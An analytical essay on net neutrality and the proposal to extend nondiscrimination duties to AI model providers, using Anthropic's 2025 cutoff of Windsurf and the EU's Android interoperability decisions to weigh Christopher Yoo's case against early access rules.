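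A dispute over Comcast soon showed how hard it can be to tell good discrimination from bad. In 2007, users discovered that Comcast was interfering with BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. Comcast said it was managing congestion, but it also sold cable television, and people used BitTorrent to share video. The FCC ordered Comcast to stop, but a court overturned the order in 2010 because the agency lacked authority. In *Network Neutrality after Comcast*, Yoo favored judging such practices case by case. That would have let a regulator examine both the congestion and Comcast's interest in protecting its television business, but only after somebody had noticed the interference.

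Frischmann said at the 2026 Silicon Flatirons conference that net neutrality had "sort of worked", since companies like Comcast and Verizon were not to blame for the internet's worst problems. But binding federal rules were in force only part of the time, so it's hard to know how much they helped.

### When should a company have to give others access?

Net neutrality is a kind of access remedy, a legal duty for a firm to let others use its facility, data or interface. Those others may be rivals or complementors, which are firms whose products work with or on top of its platform. Yoo has three general objections to such duties.

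One of Yoo's objections to rules that make owners share their networks is that they can weaken investment. Suppose a network costs 100 to build and has an even chance of earning 220 or nothing. On average it will earn 110, so it is worth building. If the owner has to share a successful network and loses a fifth of its revenue, the average falls to 88, and nobody builds it. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting the owner charge more for access, but access would then be less useful to everyone else.

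Yoo also argues that companies whose products depend on a network have no reason to sponsor a new competitor to it if they are guaranteed access. After a 2005 Supreme Court decision left content companies without guaranteed access to cable networks, Google, IBM and Intel invested in sending broadband over power lines. Google also planned a free wireless network for San Francisco. These projects support Yoo's account of the companies' incentives, but they didn't produce much competition, because power-line broadband never became a mass-market service and the San Francisco network was never built.

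Yoo (2025), in *Ecosystems in Competition Law*, describes similar efforts by phone makers that disliked depending on Google's Android. Samsung developed its own operating system, Tizen, but gave up on using it to compete with Android on phones. Huawei needed more than a decade to launch Harmony. Yoo suggests that Android may have succeeded because Google solved difficult technical problems. But these cases show that even rich complementors can fail to create an alternative or take many years to do so.

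Finally, he objects that some interfaces can't be cleanly separated. A telephone plugs into a wall socket, so the FCC could publish a technical standard and let anyone sell a phone that met it. Engineers call such a system modular because they can change one part without redesigning the others. When the connection is more complicated, a company can obey an order to give another company access and still provide slow or unreliable service. The regulator then has to supervise quality as well as price, and eventually much of the relationship between the two companies.

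Yoo finds support for this in two Supreme Court cases about telephone networks. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court refused to treat Verizon's alleged failure to give rivals adequate access as an antitrust violation, partly because such disputes are highly technical. In *AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), Justice Stephen Breyer wrote separately that the costs of compulsory sharing grow with the complexity of the facilities. He expected meaningful competition to emerge "in the unshared, not the shared, portions of the enterprise".

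The history of telephone regulation supports a more selective view of access duties. Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025), in *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, conclude that some worked well. Interconnection let customers of the new long-distance company MCI call people on the much larger Bell network. Number portability, which lets people keep their phone numbers when they change companies, brought large benefits at a modest cost. But a 1996 law that made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to rivals led to years of litigation and little lasting competition. The companies that eventually challenged the Bells were mostly cable and wireless firms with networks of their own.

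Yoo accepts that requiring access may make sense when a competing facility isn't feasible, because there is no new entrant to discourage and regulators can at least promote competition in the products that depend on the facility. He thinks this was true of local telephone service in the 1950s and 1960s, when the FCC was developing its policies on attaching equipment to the network. His disagreement with Wu was therefore largely about whether new last-mile networks were feasible in 2007. Yoo thought that falling equipment costs and wireless technology had made them feasible. Wu pointed out that Verizon was spending about $1,500 per home on fiber, even though it already owned much of the necessary infrastructure, and predicted that the incumbents would stay ahead for another decade.

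Wu was right about power lines, though Nuechterlein and Shelanski note that satellite broadband has recently become a more important competitor. This is a problem for Yoo's test, which requires a regulator to predict whether entry is feasible. If the regulator wrongly expects new networks to arrive, application companies may spend years without protection. Yoo acknowledged that waiting could hurt them but thought the long-term benefits of new networks would often outweigh the harm.

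### What does the evidence show about investment?

Briglauer and Yoo (2026), in *Efficiency and effectiveness of net neutrality rules in the mobile sector*, review the research on what these rules have done. In a February 2025 draft, Briglauer and Yoo list ten empirical studies. Four examine investment by internet providers, and all four report a negative effect. They use quite different methods:

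- George Ford and colleagues looked at how providers' share prices moved on a few days in May 2010. This measures what investors expected rather than what companies built.
- Thomas Hazlett and Joshua Wright analyzed US broadband investment from 1996 to 2014.
- Ford compared investment in US telecommunications with investment in other industries from 1980 to 2016.
- Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues (2022), in *Net neutrality and highspeed broadband networks*, compared fiber investment across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

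The agreement among four studies with such different methods gives Yoo's case some support, but all four concern fixed-line networks, while the review is about mobile ones. Only two of the ten studies use mobile data. One found less innovation in mobile apps, based on downloads in Denmark and the Netherlands on selected days, and the other found no significant effect on app use. Three more used economic models to estimate losses in overall welfare. The last found that the share prices of US internet providers fell modestly while those of content companies didn't react.

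The FCC found the research less convincing when it restored its rules in 2024. It criticized Ford's methods, and although it called the OECD study rigorous, it rejected that study's findings too. It called the research as a whole "inconclusive". Briglauer and Yoo object that regulators could justify almost any intervention this way. They would instead require evidence of benefits before regulators impose a rule. That is reasonable if regulation is costly, but it also means that a lack of research counts in favor of the providers.

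Their draft says that there is no empirical evidence for the benefits that supporters claim. This is too strong, because the draft itself discusses a study of zero-rating, the practice of not counting certain applications toward a mobile customer's data limit. In that study, the German research institute WIK looked at 32 mobile providers and found that data allowances rose after European regulators banned zero-rating, by about 3.5 gigabytes in mid-priced plans. An earlier study by the Austrian regulator had found no sign that zero-rating reduced allowances or raised prices, though its results varied with the method.

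Briglauer and Yoo also compare investment by mobile operators between 2008 and 2023. It rose by 76% in the United States and Canada but only 38% in Europe, where net neutrality rules are strict. However, it rose by 72% in Latin America, which they also describe as having strong rules, and by 45% in the Asia-Pacific countries, where rules were lighter or absent. They warn against drawing causal conclusions from these trends, and the regional pattern gives little support to either side.

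Briglauer reviews some of his own work here, and the research began during a project with Vodafone, a large mobile operator. The authors say they later developed the paper independently and received no further outside funding.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions, although they too may have interests in the outcome. In *An empirical investigation of the impacts of net neutrality*, the Internet Association, a trade group for web companies, reported no evidence of harm from the rules. A writer at Michigan State University's Quello Center criticized early claims that the FCC's 2015 rules had reduced investment as premature and selective, but did not claim that investment had increased. Even Ford (2018), in *Net Neutrality and Investment in the US*, acknowledges that the size of the effect was controversial when the FCC relied on this evidence to repeal those rules.

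The evidence gives some support to Yoo's investment argument as it applies to fixed networks, but it barely tests Wu's main concern that fear of discrimination keeps developers from creating some applications.

### What is the law now?

The United States has no federal net neutrality rules as of late 2026. The FCC adopted binding rules in 2010 and stronger ones in 2015, which it repealed in 2018 and restored in 2024. In January 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck down the restored rules in a case known as *Ohio Telecom*. The FCC had classified broadband as a "telecommunications service", which it can regulate much like telephone service. The court held that broadband is an "information service", over which the agency has much less power.

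*A Farewell to Net Neutrality* explains that the end of *Chevron* deference made this possible. Under that doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which let the FCC change its position whenever the presidency changed hands. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024, so the Sixth Circuit decided for itself what the statute meant, without ruling on whether net neutrality is good for consumers or investment.

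The advocacy groups that had defended the rules chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court, so a future FCC would probably need a new law from Congress to restore the rules. For now, federal complaints about blocking or favoritism fall mainly to antitrust law and the FTC, which is close to the case-by-case approach Yoo recommended. States can still adopt stricter rules. California has its own net neutrality law, which a different federal appeals court upheld in 2022 and the Sixth Circuit's decision did not overturn.

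## Should AI companies have to deal equally with rivals?

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the startup Windsurf's access to its Claude models. Windsurf sold an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request, and its default model was based on Claude. Some policy experts now want a law against such cutoffs. Yoo thinks it is too early for a general rule, because companies that favor their own products or partners can help consumers as well as harm them, and nobody yet knows how AI platforms will develop.

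### Why did Windsurf lose access to Claude?

In early May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. About four weeks later, Windsurf announced that Anthropic was ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for three Claude models, with less than a week's notice (Cognition, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025). Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity and that other suppliers could not replace enough of it in time. It stopped offering the models directly to free users, who could still connect their own Anthropic accounts, and cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

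According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, and "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited a shortage of computing power. But nobody had confirmed the sale, as Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) pointed out, so Anthropic had cut off a company that was still independent. Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, suggest another motive, that Anthropic was building up its own coding agent, Claude Code. This is an inference from Anthropic's incentives, and Kaplan did not mention it.

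The sale to OpenAI never closed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf. By July 16, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. The disruption lasted about six weeks, though some customers had already left. Access returned only after the OpenAI deal had collapsed, so we can't tell whether competition would have made Anthropic reverse its decision.

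### What would model neutrality require?

Ramzanali and Rajan propose model neutrality, a rule requiring AI model providers to treat similarly placed customers alike, including the providers' own applications. They borrow the idea from net neutrality and much of the wording from the Communications Act of 1934, which bars telephone companies from "unjust or unreasonable discrimination". Their draft law applies this standard to price, speed, reliability, usage limits and access to new versions of a model.

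It would also ban a provider from forcing customers to buy an unrelated product along with its model, charging them for switching to another model, or using an application company's confidential business information to compete with that company. When computing power was scarce, the provider could not put its own products or partners first. It would have to publish its prices and its policies on service quality and denying service. It could still sell faster service at a higher price and refuse customers for reasons such as fraud, security or sanctions.

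The main argument for the rule is that model providers have a conflict of interest. Anthropic sells Claude to companies that compete with Claude Code. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, which makes legal software, so OpenAI has a reason to give Harvey better service than other legal startups. Ramzanali and Rajan think most of the value of AI will come from applications, and they don't want model providers to choose which applications succeed.

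They say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. This is less certain than they suggest, because it depends on whether a company that may soon belong to Anthropic's biggest competitor is "similarly situated" to other customers. The rule is also unclear when computing power is short. Suppose a provider can handle 100 requests a second, its own coding agent would use 60 and outside agents would use 80. The provider could not serve itself first and leave 40 for everyone else. But the draft doesn't specify whether it should divide capacity in proportion to demand, which would give its own agent about 43, or use some other method.

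The draft also covers far more companies than those that prompted it. An earlier bill in Congress, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have applied only to large platforms that regulators had designated. Ramzanali and Rajan set no minimum size, and they define a foundation model so broadly that a small company's spam filter might qualify. As written, the draft would burden new model developers as well as leading ones, though a legislature could fix this fairly easily.

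### Yoo's reply

Yoo answered Ramzanali at the Silicon Flatirons conference in February 2026. He began by saying that vertical integration has mixed effects, which Ramzanali had partly conceded by saying that Claude Code was a good tool because Anthropic had built it around its own model. Yoo then compared biotechnology, where independent companies combine their work in many ways, with carmaking. Carmakers such as Toyota have traditionally relied on dedicated parts suppliers and dealers, and consumers benefit from competition between whole systems. AI might end up like either industry, and a neutrality rule would favor the biotechnology model.

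He also argued that access duties work best once a platform is essentially complete, because regulators are then dividing up something that already exists. AI companies, however, are still spending heavily to build their platforms. This is a version of his argument that forced sharing weakens investment.

His third argument is that regulators who standardize too early may choose the wrong design. Research on "dominant designs" finds that new technologies often go through a period of competing designs before one wins. If all customers want the same thing, one common interface may emerge without a rule, but several specialized interfaces may be better if customers want different things.

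This last argument is a weak objection to model neutrality, which does not require a standard interface. Each provider could design its own and change it at will, as long as it treated similar customers alike. Regulators also would not have to decide where to divide the system, since Anthropic and OpenAI already sell access to their models. Yoo's concern about supervision is more serious. A regulator could easily see that Windsurf had lost access, but it would struggle to tell whether Claude Code worked better because of favoritism or because Anthropic's engineers had designed both Claude Code and the model.

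### Is an "ecosystem" different from a market?

A provider can have power over its customers without having a monopoly. Anthropic received about 40% of spending on access to models in 2025, according to figures Ramzanali and Rajan take from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Courts rarely find monopoly power at that share, so Windsurf would probably have had a weak monopolization case. Supporters of ecosystem theory think antitrust misses this kind of power because it analyzes one market at a time.

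Yoo criticized the theory in his 2025 essay on ecosystems. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on defining markets describe a digital ecosystem as a core product with several secondary products connected to it. Under the guidelines, regulators can often analyze ecosystems the same way as bundles or aftermarkets (markets for products, such as printer ink, that people buy after the main one). For other cases, the guidelines list factors such as network effects, switching costs and multihoming. Yoo objects that they don't explain how to weigh these factors, which can point in opposite directions. He also asks what the concept of an ecosystem adds to existing law on vertical integration if an ecosystem is just a set of complementary products.

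The strategy scholar Michael Jacobides and the competition lawyer Ioannis Lianos offer a more specific test. As Yoo describes it, a company must hold a "central position", which depends on things like setting rules and controlling services that others need, and its ecosystem must be of "paramount importance" to other companies' business. Yoo replies that a company can reach this position by making a better product. If the position itself is grounds for liability, the law punishes success and companies have less reason to innovate. For this reason, US law also requires exclusionary conduct.

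Jacobides and Lianos's best reply is that their test could identify which companies to watch, while regulators would still have to prove that a particular practice was harmful. That would answer most of Yoo's objection about success. They could also point out that a company can control businesses it doesn't own. Anthropic disrupted Windsurf's business within a week without buying it, and an analysis that looked only for mergers or monopolies could miss this. But Yoo is right that the boundaries are unclear. Many ordinary suppliers could disrupt a customer's business by refusing to sell, and Jacobides and Lianos need to explain which of them should concern antitrust regulators.

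### When do AI partnerships help?

Yoo uses two well-known economic arguments to defend integration and partnerships in AI. The first comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's work on general-purpose technologies, which many industries can build on. Suppose improving a model would cost its developer 10 and bring it 8 in extra profit, while application companies would gain 6. The improvement is worth 14 in total, but the developer would lose 2 by making it. If the developer also owned applications that earned 4 of the 6, it would receive 12, which is more than the cost of 10, and would go ahead.

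The same reasoning can count against integration. A better application increases demand for the model it runs on, so application companies benefit model developers too. If these companies expect the developer to copy their product or cut off their access to the model, they will invest less.

The second argument comes from David Teece's work on how innovators profit from their inventions. Suppose an AI developer must spend 60 to build a model that works only on one cloud company's chips and will earn 100. If they negotiate after the developer has spent the money, the cloud company can demand half the earnings. The developer would get 50 and lose 10, so it won't build the model. If they agree beforehand that the developer will receive 70, both can profit. Yoo concludes that some investments may not happen without early partnerships.

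Like the developer in this example, Windsurf had already built its product when Anthropic withdrew. Teece would have advised it to sign a long-term supply contract first. That may be realistic for OpenAI when it negotiates with Microsoft, but a new startup has much less to offer a model provider.

Howard Shelanski was more worried than Yoo about how partnerships affect companies outside them. At Silicon Flatirons, he focused on computing power and training data. A developer with a large long-term contract for Nvidia's chips might have an advantage that newcomers can't match, and Google might have one in video because it owns YouTube. He also questioned Google's agreement for Gemini to power Apple's Siri, because it could help Google keep its position in search as people move to voice assistants. Yoo saw a possible benefit in the deal, which might help Google catch up if it was behind in AI.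 Shelanski said he didn't know enough to judge whether the deal was illegal, but that a regulator with access to the contracts should examine it.

Many of the largest partnerships are not exclusive, which makes foreclosure less likely. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and both sell Claude through their cloud services. Microsoft was the only cloud provider for developing OpenAI's models for several years, but no longer is. But an FTC investigation found that one large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for advanced chips to serve an AI developer it had partnered with. A partnership can therefore hurt outsiders even if both partners are free to work with others, so regulators have good reason to examine how companies allocate scarce chips as well as whether their contracts are exclusive.

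### What can telephone history tell us?

Yoo often uses telephone regulation to show how difficult access rules are. David Lawrence draws a more favorable lesson from it in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, an essay he wrote in early 2024 while he was policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

The Bell System once controlled more than 85% of local telephone service and 82% of the market for telephone equipment. It barred customers from attaching other companies' devices to its lines. The FCC began to open the network with its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, which eventually led to the standard telephone jack. The number of equipment companies nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem followed.

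Lawrence also discusses the breakup of Bell, which separated its local telephone companies from the rest of the business. The local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Bell's manufacturer, Western Electric, in 1982, but only 58% in 1986. Patenting in telecommunications increased and became more diverse, while Bell's laboratories produced as many high-quality patents as before. Lawrence suggests that standard interfaces could similarly help AI applications compete, even if only a few companies can afford to train the models.

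*Carterfone* is evidence for access rules. But the fall from 92% to 58% happened after the buyers and the seller no longer belonged to the same company, so it is better evidence for separating model developers from applications, which goes much further than requiring neutrality.

*Carterfone* also fits Yoo's exception for networks that no one can realistically duplicate. Bell had finished most of its network by 1968, and a telephone needs only a simple connection to it. AI models change every few months, and an interface designed for chatbots in 2023 might have suited coding agents badly. Lawrence himself thinks that competition between telephone networks encouraged upgrades more than rules requiring companies to share their networks did. His history therefore supports standard interfaces for a mature AI industry more than it supports standardizing now.

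### Does waiting help the incumbents?

Elettra Bietti worried at Silicon Flatirons that incumbents were gaining power too quickly for regulators. She pointed out that Google was using Gmail data to train Gemini and that Meta was using data from Instagram and Messenger. She also stressed that Google controls many of the products people would use to reach a competing AI service. She suggested that regulators experiment with ex ante rules alongside case-by-case enforcement.

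Bietti also described how dependent companies can end up defending an incumbent. Mozilla, whose Firefox browser competes with Chrome, opposed forcing Google to sell Chrome, and Bietti attributed this to the revenue Mozilla receives from Google. Yoo's claim that complementors are natural sponsors of new competition will hold for some companies, but Mozilla is a good counterexample.

Narechania and Sitaraman argue more broadly for acting early, because concentration in AI models could lead to high prices, poor service and discrimination against application companies. They recommend rules like those for utilities, including nondiscrimination duties. Ramzanali and Rajan add that suing each model developer separately would be a game of "whack-a-mole".

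Yoo replied that an ex ante rule makes sense when regulators know where to draw the line, when the technology is stable enough for the line to stay in the right place, and when the banned practice is so rarely useful that little is lost by prohibiting it. He thinks AI currently meets none of these conditions. His argument is persuasive for exclusive contracts, which can finance new investment, but less so for fees for switching to another model. A ban on those fees would be easy to define and seems unlikely to prevent much that is useful.

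### How has the EU opened Android to AI rivals?

The European Union has gone furthest in testing ex ante access rules for AI. In January 2026, the European Commission began proceedings under the Digital Markets Act to specify how Google must open Android to competing AI assistants, and it issued binding decisions on July 16. Under the first, users will be able to call up another assistant by voice, as they can with "Hey Google", and have it carry out tasks in other apps, such as booking a taxi, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The second requires Google to share search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search, from January 2027.

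Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares the final Android decision with the draft from April. The Commission kept 12 of the 13 features it had planned to open, but for five of them, Google can require an assistant to pass certification by Google or an authority it approves. These include some of the features most useful to a competitor, such as reading data from other apps and carrying out tasks in them. In an earlier decision, the Commission had refused to let Apple choose who would benefit from interoperability. It may have been more cautious this time because an AI agent that can control a phone creates greater security risks.

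Applicants will have to show, for example, that they have adequately protected their assistants against "key agentic risks". The Commission will find it hard to check whether Google applies such a vague standard fairly. This supports Yoo's view that complicated access duties lead to continuing supervision. At the February conference, he cited the EU's slow progress as a sign that these remedies are difficult.

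Both sides can cite the timetable. The Commission reached a binding decision in less than six months, much faster than in most antitrust cases. But Google's general duty to provide interoperability took effect in March 2024, and the Commission expects users to start benefiting in July 2027, more than three years later. Wolters Kluwer gives August 2027 as the main deadline and August 2028 for voice activation. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google has appealed both decisions to the EU's General Court, arguing that they would weaken privacy and security.

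These decisions address a different problem from Windsurf's. They give AI companies access to Android, a mature platform that even Samsung failed to replace on phones. By Yoo's reasoning, the case for access to Android is stronger than the case for access to AI models, where new companies have entered and overtaken the leaders.

### What would justify intervention for Yoo?

A student at Silicon Flatirons asked what conduct would justify antitrust action under a wait-and-see approach. Yoo said he would look first for a plausible way the conduct could harm consumers, then for a market structure that made the harm likely, and then for a remedy that would work. He did not name a particular practice or market share.

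The Windsurf dispute shows how hard these conditions are to apply. Harm was plausible, since customers lost convenient access to models they wanted and other startups had reason to fear the same treatment. The market was also concentrated. In Menlo's 2025 figures, Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. Those shares produce a score above 2,800 on the index Yoo once used for broadband, well above the threshold he applied then. However, OpenAI had held half the market at the end of 2023, so the leader changed within two years. Ramzanali himself said that startups he knew treated the leading models largely as commodities and designed their products to switch between them.

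The remedy might be the easiest part if it were narrow enough. Windsurf's immediate problem was having too little time to find other capacity. A minimum notice period would have helped, and a regulator could enforce it without judging the quality of anyone's service. Ramzanali and Rajan's disclosure rules are also close to what Yoo recommended for broadband in 2007. Both measures would make it safer to build on someone else's model, though a provider could still favor its own applications.

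Following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Yoo allows an exception for consequences that are catastrophic or irreversible. He doubted that competition in AI had reached that point, partly because the companies weren't making money. Bietti essentially argues that the consequences may become irreversible before regulators act. Yoo also argued against precautionary regulation by citing Sunstein's point that a decision not to act is still a decision, and that preferring the status quo requires a reason. That point applies equally to waiting. Yoo's reason for waiting is that the technology is still changing too quickly, and he accepted that ex ante rules might make sense once it settles.
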